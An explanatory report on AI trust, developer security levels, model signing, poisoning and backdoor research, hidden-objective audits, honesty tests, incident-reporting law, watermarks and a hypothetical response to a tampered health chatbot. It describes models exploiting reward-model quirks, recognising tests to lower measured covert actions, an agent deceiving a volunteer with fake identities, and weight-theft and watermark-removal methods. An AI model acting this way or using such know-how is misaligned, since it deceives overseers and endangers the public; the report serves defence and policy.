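ABC's pollsters asked in April and again in October which political party people trusted to handle AI, and each time about half trusted neither. The two polls span the whole summer, but they measure trust in politicians, which was already low, rather than trust in AI companies or chatbots.

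In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most worried that models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use models to harm others. The public therefore seems to fear misuse somewhat more than misalignment, though the question was about harm in general rather than deception. These attitudes may have been common before the incidents, since only 27% of respondents to the Bentley–Gallup survey, published in late July, trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

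Opinion of AI was already getting worse before the summer. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March, about one point a month. At that rate, the share of people against AI would have risen about another seven points by October even without new incidents. Polls taken before and after the summer would have to show a larger change than that before anyone could reasonably attribute it to the incidents.

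Quinnipiac's other questions suggest that fear about jobs is a more likely reason for the growing hostility to AI than a loss of trust in what chatbots say. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 76% doubted AI's accuracy, the same share as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points to 70%.

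## Safeguards at AI developers and what tests of them show

A developer can try to protect its model from theft, check it for tampering and test it for deception before releasing it. Experts have worked out the protections against theft in some detail, but they disagree about how well the strongest ones would work. Researchers have also found hidden faults in finished models, but they had planted most of those faults themselves, and having the model's weights and training data helped a great deal.

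### Security levels

RAND consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, including bribery, break-ins and hacking. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND then proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
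| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access logs and a second check at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
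| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except those in use by customers |

Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it, and a single gap can make the other protections ineffective. For example, a company could guard its main servers well and still have its model weights stolen because a researcher kept a copy on a less secure machine.

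RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, not on trials comparing attacks on protected and unprotected systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed completely about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an attacker. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres.

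Developers' claims are hard to compare with this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable states. This resembles SL3, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, while SL3 counts disloyal employees among the main attackers it is meant to stop. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends particular RAND levels for models with dangerous abilities, which is not the same as claiming to have reached them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting closed models published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said the current position was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could offer only a personal estimate of it.

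Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned its leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to a report in The Indian Express. Three said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly, and one source said that in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. These accounts are better evidence of OpenAI's past practices than of how well it protects its model weights today.

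### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a large model's weights helps defenders because the file takes time to send. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could send it out in about 2.8 hours, perhaps before anyone arrived for work. At one megabyte a second, it would take 11.6 days, giving security staff much longer to notice and cut the connection.

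The limit has to apply to the whole system. If a company allowed one megabyte a second from each of 100 servers, a thief who controlled them all could send a different part of the file from each and again finish in 2.8 hours. The thief could also halve the time by compressing the weights to half a byte each, which would make the copy slightly worse.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Which view is right may depend on the service. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so one megabyte a second is enough for some 29 million answers a day. That would be sufficient for a medium-sized text service but not for a company that also sends its customers pictures and video. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that it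 had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building or leaking a copy that a customer already holds, as happened with Mistral's model. It also does not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's ordinary answers, or tampering with the model in place. Leaked know-how is a separate problem, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have proposed another set of five levels for it.

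### Signed files and tamper-proof logs

Against tampering, a developer can sign its model file much as it would sign a piece of software:

1. The developer runs the file through a standard calculation that produces a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Anyone who downloads the model recalculates the fingerprint and uses the developer's public key to confirm that it matches the signed one.

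Banerjee and Aarne consider model signing the most promising defence against a model swap. A town council that downloaded an altered model from an unofficial website would find that the signature did not match.

A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. Suppose an attacker plants false articles about a vaccine online, and the developer trains a model on them and then signs it. A newspaper that downloads the model will find the signature valid, but the model will repeat the attacker's claims. The signature would also be valid if an employee had replaced the weights just before the signing.

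Developers can reduce this problem by signing the copies of a model that they save at each stage of training. If a later copy is faulty, investigators can establish which stage introduced the fault. But a signature on a file does not cover the copy in a computer's memory, which is what Eclypsium altered. It also does little for people who use an assistant through a website, because they never see the file. A stolen copy will also pass the check unless the thief alters it.

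Tamper-evident logs record who had access to the weights and training data and what they changed. In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An administrator who controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating the fingerprints, so the company should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone the administrator doesn't control.

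Logs are most useful when someone already suspects a problem, because they can record a harmful change accurately without any sign that it is harmful. If an employee who is allowed to add training data adds poisoned examples, the log will show a routine addition. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access.

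Some tampering is crude enough to find without either method. If somebody sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible, and random changes to the weights make the model's error rate jump above that of copies saved earlier. These checks mostly catch sabotage rather than changes meant to mislead people.

### Audits of training data

Developers can audit training data to try to catch poisoned material before a model learns from it. They can filter out suspicious documents and record where the rest came from. Checking training data for signs of tampering is also part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

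Filters make poisoning harder for an outsider who plants text on public websites, because he can't be sure that a developer will collect the text or that it will pass the filters. The smaller datasets that developers later use to teach a model how to behave come mostly from private sources, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. But Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check these datasets less carefully, and an insider can study the filters first. Outsiders may be able to influence this later training through the ratings that users give to answers. A group could coax an assistant into slanted answers and give each one a thumbs-up, which might slowly shift the model if the developer trained on those ratings.

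Two recent experiments suggest that filtering has serious limits. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, but the judge still failed to remove the poisoned examples. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues, describes a backdoor created with training data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent aims of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*, so an auditor who read every example would have found nothing harmful. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of the robot in that film.

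Records of where training data came from are still useful after a model has been trained. If a developer learns that a website was planting false medical claims, it can look up which of its models were trained on data from that website and test or retrain them.

### Searching a finished model for a hidden aim

If poisoned data can get past a filter, auditors need to examine the model trained on it. They can ask the model many questions or look for patterns in its weights and internal activity.

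In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an aim they knew nothing about. The aim concerned reward models, the separate models that developers use to score answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. It also began to exploit others, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores, whether or not the answers served the user.

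Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. They searched the data, got the model to give revealing answers, and used a technique that identifies concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only put questions to the model and did not discover the aim.

This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents that openly described the quirks. A competent attacker would leave fewer clues. Only one team's failure suggests that access is important, although it makes sense that people who can examine more of the evidence do better.

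Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to AI agents, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Automated audits are cheap enough to run on every new model, but at these rates a clean result should reassure people only slightly. For someone who thought a model had a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, a clean result from the combined method should lower that to about 6%, even if the method never raised a false alarm.

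### Honesty tests and models that recognise them

An honesty test has to distinguish a lie from a mistake. The MASK benchmark, published by Ren and colleagues in 2025, does this by asking about the same fact twice. The testers first ask neutrally to find the model's normal answer. They then pressure it to answer differently, for example by making it the spokesman for a company that would prefer another answer. If the answer changes to suit the company, they count it as a lie. Larger models were more factually accurate but not generally more honest, so a developer can't assume that a more accurate model will also be more honest.

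MASK is fairly good evidence about models under pressure from whoever is instructing them. It is less informative about a misaligned model with its own aims, which might answer both questions falsely and so appear consistent.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models' written reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of being in a test, and the researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests.

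Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real conversations in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model's ability to recognise safety tests can greatly reduce the rate of deception they measure. Suppose a model deceives people in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.01%, or about one deceptive answer in 10,000 questions, and may well dismiss it as a fluke.

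More realistic tests should help, as should checking the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions on the assumption that it might be compromised. This suits agents, because a monitor can compare their actions with their instructions. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the monitor would need to know the true answer to recognise a false one.

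### Outside evaluators and staged release

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial reason to be satisfied with the result. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's code requires independent outside evaluation unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one that has already passed, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. California's law only requires large developers to state how much they involved outsiders.

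Outside testers do find deception, as AISI did when an agent in its hacking tests created fake identities. That agent also tried to deceive a real volunteer, so evaluators need good security of their own. They also need good access to the model, and the developer usually decides what access to give. An evaluator who can only question a model is in the same position as the team that failed to find the hidden aim.

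Staged release means giving a model to a small group before everyone else. It limits how many people a fault can harm and lets the developer see how the model behaves with people who are not testing it, but it only helps if someone notices the fault. OpenAI's small trial of a flattering version of GPT-4o did not expose the problem, probably because users liked the answers. Such a trial is also likely to miss deception, because people who believe a false answer have no reason to complain about it. To catch deception, the developer would have to check a sample of the answers against the facts as well as count complaints.

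### What developers have to report

When these safeguards fail, the law sometimes requires the developer to tell a public authority. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to include only the most advanced. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold and nearly identical definitions, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the EU's rules for reporting incidents.

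| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts that count | Those that cause death or bodily injury | Same | Serious security breaches, including removal of the weights |
| Deceptions that count | A model deceives its developer to evade control and so raises the risk of catastrophe | Same | None as such, but the harm it causes may count |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 5 days for a serious security breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
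| Who is told | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public is told | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2028 | Nothing under the incident rules |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

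The American definitions leave out most of the deception that could damage public trust. If someone stole a leading model and used it for a year of election propaganda, neither law would require the developer to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. A developer would likewise have to report tampering if the altered model told a man with chest pain to stay at home and he died, but not if it gave a million voters a false account of a candidate.

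The clause on deception is also narrow. It covers a model that deceives its developer, not one that deceives only the public, and it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

New York considered a broader list of reportable incidents, which according to National Law Review included theft or escape of the weights and unauthorised use of a model, but the amended text does not contain it. The EU's code is closer to that list, because removing the weights can count as a serious breach even if nobody is injured. BCLP, a law firm, gives the reporting deadlines as two days and five days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that for disruption of critical infrastructure,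 a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warns that the code's criteria for serious incidents are unclear, which gives developers some freedom to decide what to report.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the weeks in which the agent's access to the Medicare portal went undetected.

The California law's opening findings state that public trust would benefit significantly from more information about advanced AI. The law nevertheless exempts incident reports from public-records requests, on the grounds that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response. That is a fair reason to delay publication until a weakness is fixed, but the exemption has no end date. The yearly summary will be anonymized, so people misled by an AI assistant could read it without learning that their assistant was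 involved.

Both states do forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A large developer that breaks this rule or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million in New York for repeat violations. The rule would not normally apply to a company that falsely denied that its assistant had misled people about an election, because the denial would not concern a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

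## Safeguards at public institutions and what tests of them show

The public relies on newsrooms, election offices, courts and health agencies for accurate information, and these institutions use AI to draft text and answer questions. A forger could use a stolen model to imitate one of them, and a tampered model could mislead their staff. Marks on content help people detect forgeries if they check them, but not false announcements that an institution itself publishes because a model misled the writer. Institutions therefore also need controls on their own use of AI.

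### Provenance records

The main standard for recording where content came from is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media organisations that develops it. It uses the same kind of fingerprint and signature as a signed model file:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a fingerprint of the picture, video or sound file.
2. It writes a record containing the fingerprint and some statements about the file, such as when the camera took the picture or whether AI generated it.
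3. It signs the record with a secret key and adds a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If someone edits the file in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and shows who signed.

A valid record proves that a particular signer made the statements in it about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure feature on a Nikon camera could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and cancelled the certificates.

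Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded files. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to open.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys a provenance record. In the best-known method for text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups before the model generates each token, and the software makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting how often the text uses the favoured group.

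Suppose that the groups are equally large and a watermarked text takes 65% of its tokens from the favoured one. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would then have 130 favoured tokens. An ordinary passage of that length would have about 100, and fewer than one in 50,000 would reach 130 by chance. A watermarked passage of 20 tokens would have only 13 favoured tokens, and about one in eight ordinary passages would reach that number by chance. A watermark is therefore weak evidence about a headline or a short post.

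A detected watermark suggests that a particular company's system produced or edited the content, but it doesn't show whether the content is true. Someone could even use a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph by having an AI tool make a trivial change to it. The tool might mark the result, and they could then cite the mark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

Anyone can weaken a text watermark by having another model reword the passage. Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* that an attacker can remove an image watermark by adding noise to the picture and having a generative model rebuild it. The attack removed more than 90% of the marks made by one method that had withstood ordinary editing.

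A thief may not need to remove a watermark. In the text method above, the software that picks each token adds the watermark. That software isn't part of the weights, so a stolen copy run with ordinary software produces unmarked text. The early public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting one line of code. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but anyone who has the weights can try to train it out. A thief can also avoid provenance records by using software that doesn't write them. Ferrara notes more generally that watermarks do not address media produced outside the systems that apply them.

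### Marking genuine content or marking fakes

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures online are AI-made, and 80 of those come from services that mark their output. A detector that found every mark would leave 920 unmarked pictures, 20 of them AI-made. AI-made pictures would then be about 2% of the unmarked pictures, compared with 10% of all the pictures. That drop would probably overstate the protection, because the 20 would probably include most of the pictures made to deceive, whose makers had a reason to avoid the marks.

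An election office can sign all the genuine recordings it issues, a safeguard that works without the forger's co-operation. Someone with a stolen model might imitate the director's voice perfectly and still be unable to produce the office's signature. The check would work equally well against an open-weight model or a human impersonator.

Signing works only if people know that the office signs everything and their phones show them the signature. It is much less useful for text, which people copy into messages without the signature. Someone who receives a message about a changed polling place has to check the office's website. Signatures could also increase the liar's dividend by making real but unsigned recordings easier to dismiss as fake. A politician filmed by a bystander could say that a real video would have been signed, although most genuine phone videos aren't.

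Signing genuine content should help public institutions more than marking AI content, because institutions publish through a few official channels and the deceptive fakes they most need to expose are the least likely to be marked. Marks are still useful for the much larger number of AI pictures that people make without meaning to deceive anyone and that later circulate without explanation.

### What EU law now requires

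The EU's AI Act uses both hidden marks and visible labels to identify AI content, but does not require anyone to sign genuine content. The European Commission's *Article 50*, a consolidated text that includes this year's amendments, places the marking and labelling duties on providers, who develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | From |
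|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that talks to people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates text, sound, pictures or video | Put a machine-readable mark on the output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
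| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the December date by giving existing systems four more months to meet the marking rule. It did not delay the other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organisations don't have to label content they generated before August.

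Public authorities can be deployers, and the Commission's list of matters of public interest includes politics, the administration of justice and public health. A court, election office or health agency that publishes unreviewed AI text therefore has to label it, as a newspaper does. The exemption for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer knows the subject and examines the substance, not just the spelling.

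This exemption gives institutions a good reason to have an expert read what they publish, but it also means that readers may never learn that AI was involved. If a health agency's reviewer missed a subtle falsehood from a tampered model, the page would carry no label and still comply with the law. Article 50 covers where content came from, not whether it is accurate, so a false answer that is correctly marked also complies.

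The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can meet these duties. It treats no single kind of mark as sufficient, so it generally calls for both signed metadata (a record attached to the file) and a hidden watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which the code doesn't require for very short text.

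IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. It also points out that fact-checkers now have to upload a suspicious image separately to each AI company's detection tool. Companies that sign the code must have a shared way of directing such queries by 2 February 2027.

The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet, so companies will at first judge their marks by their own tests. That makes it hard to tell whether a watermark that passes its maker's tests is robust in practice. The law covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but someone already hiding a stolen model is unlikely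 to mark its output.

### Do labels and warnings help people?

Labels on AI-made content are already fairly common. In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, 24% of people had seen one in the past week. The survey took place soon after Article 50 began to apply, but only three of the nine countries are in the EU, so the figure is a poor measure of the law's effect.

In a study published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. People thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. People reacted this way because they assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. If a newsroom uses AI to polish a reporter's headline,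 labelling it just "AI-generated" would therefore mislead readers about AI's role.

In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling a message as AI-written did not significantly change how persuasive it was. The 1,601 American participants read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

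The difference may come from what people were reading. A headline gives almost no reasons, so readers have to judge it by its source, while a policy message contains arguments, which seem as good or bad whoever wrote them. If this is right, labels would do least against conversational AI, which persuades by supplying many apparent facts and whose users already know they are talking to an AI.

General warnings about misinformation can make people doubt accurate information. In two experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people spot the fakes, but made them more likely to call real videos fake. Hoes and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) tested several measures against misinformation, including fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of the problem, on 6,127 people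 in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. All of them reduced belief in false claims but also made people more doubtful about true ones, which is a serious drawback when most of the news people see is true.

Warnings about a specific fake don't always work either. In experiments that Clark and Lewandowsky published in 2026, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many let it influence their judgement of that person even after a warning that the video was fake, including some who said they believed the warning.

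Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people became more inclined to believe the false headlines without one. Readers who get used to seeing labels on AI content could likewise become more inclined to believe unlabeled false text from a stolen model.

A label that explains more may work better. Toff and Simon found that Americans trusted a news organisation less when it labelled an article as AI-generated, even though they did not rate the article as less accurate. Listing the article's sources removed most of this loss of trust. A health agency might do better to name the pharmacist who checked a page and link to the evidence than to say only that AI helped to write it. But a list of sources also reassures readers of a false article, unless they open the sources.

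### Controls on an institution's own use of AI

Expert review is the most obvious control, and serious errors can get through without it. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that members of their staff had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. These were ordinary errors by models that had not been tampered with. A tampered model's falsehoods would be harder to catch if whoever tampered with it had chosen them to look plausible.

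Reviewers need to check a model's output against a source other than the model. If a newspaper's fact-checker asks another service built on the same model, agreement between the two is very weak evidence that a claim is true. For claims about a medicine, a reference work maintained by pharmacists is a better second source. Institutions should ask suppliers which model each product uses, because the product's name may not reveal it. Even different models can repeat the same mistake if they find it on the same website.

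Nobody can review every answer from a chatbot. Suppose a health agency's service holds 4,000 conversations a day and staff read 200 of them at random. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous answer, staff will find one about every five days, after about 20 have occurred. The agency can also ask the chatbot the same set of questions with known answers every morning. A sudden change in its answers would be a reason to investigate, though this test would miss a backdoor if the questions didn't contain its trigger.

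Logs make it possible to find the other 19 answers. Each entry should hold the question, the answer, the time, the exact model version, the model's instructions, any web pages it consulted and the name of anyone who approved the answer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of record "decision–action lineage" and extend it to the action that followed and its effects. A court might therefore record both an AI summary and the rulings that drew on it.

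Health questions are private, so an agency has good reason to delete its conversation logs quickly. But if it deletes them after 30 days and then learns of a fault that began three months earlier, it will have lost about two-thirds of the evidence. As a compromise, it could keep the conversations longer but store contact details separately, under stricter control.

An institution also needs to be able to switch the model off without closing the service. An election office whose only source of polling-place information is a chatbot will be reluctant to turn it off the day before a vote, even if it suspects tampering. The office should keep a plain list of polling places and enough telephone staff to replace the chatbot, and name in advance who may order the switch. Practising the switch once or twice would show whether it works.

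### A health agency with an altered model

In a hypothetical case, this agency learns on 10 November that somebody altered its model around 10 August. The service held about 368,000 conversations between those dates. The agency doesn't yet know which answers were false, who was responsible or whether the alteration affected anything else.

The institution should stop the public from using the model within minutes and send people to a nurses' telephone line and to pages that staff wrote without the model. The technicians should disconnect the affected computers but copy their memory before shutting them down, because a restart would erase any change made only in memory. They should also save the model file and protect the logs from deletion.

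The agency should tell the public about the alteration the same day, because waiting for a complete list of errors would leave people following dangerous advice. The notice can say that the service is closed, that someone altered the model in August and that the agency is still checking which answers were wrong. It should ask anyone who changed a treatment on the service's advice to phone before changing it again, because a frightened patient who suddenly stops taking a medicine could come to more harm than the false answer would have caused.

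Research on disclosure mostly supports disclosing quickly. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, published in 2005, people found an organisation more credible when it revealed its own crisis than when someone else did. People who found the organisation more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. A company might welcome that, but the agency needs patients to take the danger seriously, so it should state the possible harm plainly.

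Petersen and colleagues studied a closer case in 2021, when they showed people in the US and Denmark descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Open information about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. The participants were reading about a product and had not just learned that the authority had given them false advice, so the agency can't count on a gain in trust.

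Over the next few days, the agency has to establish what the model told people. Staff can put the logged questions to a version known to predate the alteration and compare its answers with those in the log. They should use the exact wording, because a backdoor might depend on a particular phrase. If the advice differs in substance in 11,040 conversations, or 3%, ten clinicians who each review 280 a day would need about four days to check them. They should begin with conversations about medicines and emergency symptoms. They should also check a random sample of the conversations where the advice did not differ against medical references, in case the older version was faulty too.

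Suppose reviewers discover that an agency's model told 640 people on blood thinners that they could safely take ibuprofen, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. The agency should contact these people as soon as it identifies them, without waiting for the review to end. If only 400 left contact details, it can try to reach the rest through pharmacists, who know which customers collect blood thinners.

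The agency must also find out where else it used the model. Someone may have drafted a leaflet with it in September, or a nurse on the telephone line may have been reading its answers aloud. Staff should withdraw any material they can't quickly verify and tell the hospitals and newspapers that reused it. They should post the correction at the original web address, where people and other chatbots will look for it. The agency should also send its findings to the supplier, which can then warn its other customers and meet any duty to report the incident.

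Correcting these beliefs will be harder than correcting most misinformation. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections usually don't fully remove a falsehood's influence. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, people had heard it repeatedly, or time had passed before the correction. All three conditions may well apply to a health agency's regular users after three months. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original falsehood, which is a good reason for the agency to issue this one under its own name.

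The message should start with the correct advice, which is that people on blood thinners should not take ibuprofen unless their doctor has told them to. It can then say that the service gave the wrong advice between August and November because someone had altered its model. The explanation makes the correction more coherent, which the same review found helpful, and lets people work out whether it applies to them.

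The agency will probably lose some trust even if it does all this well. Freitag and colleagues found in *The Corrections Dilemma* that corrections to news articles made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. The agency shouldn't soften the correction to avoid that loss, since its service was unreliable for three months. It can give people better reason to rely on it later by publishing how many answers were false, how many of the affected people it reached and what it changed.

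It should reopen the service last, using a different model or a copy of the model from before 10 August, because a backup from September would restore the fault. Staff should first test the replacement on the logged questions that produced dangerous answers, then offer it for a few low-risk subjects while clinicians read a larger share of its replies. If they still don't know how the attacker got in, they should keep the service closed, because he could alter the replacement in the same way.
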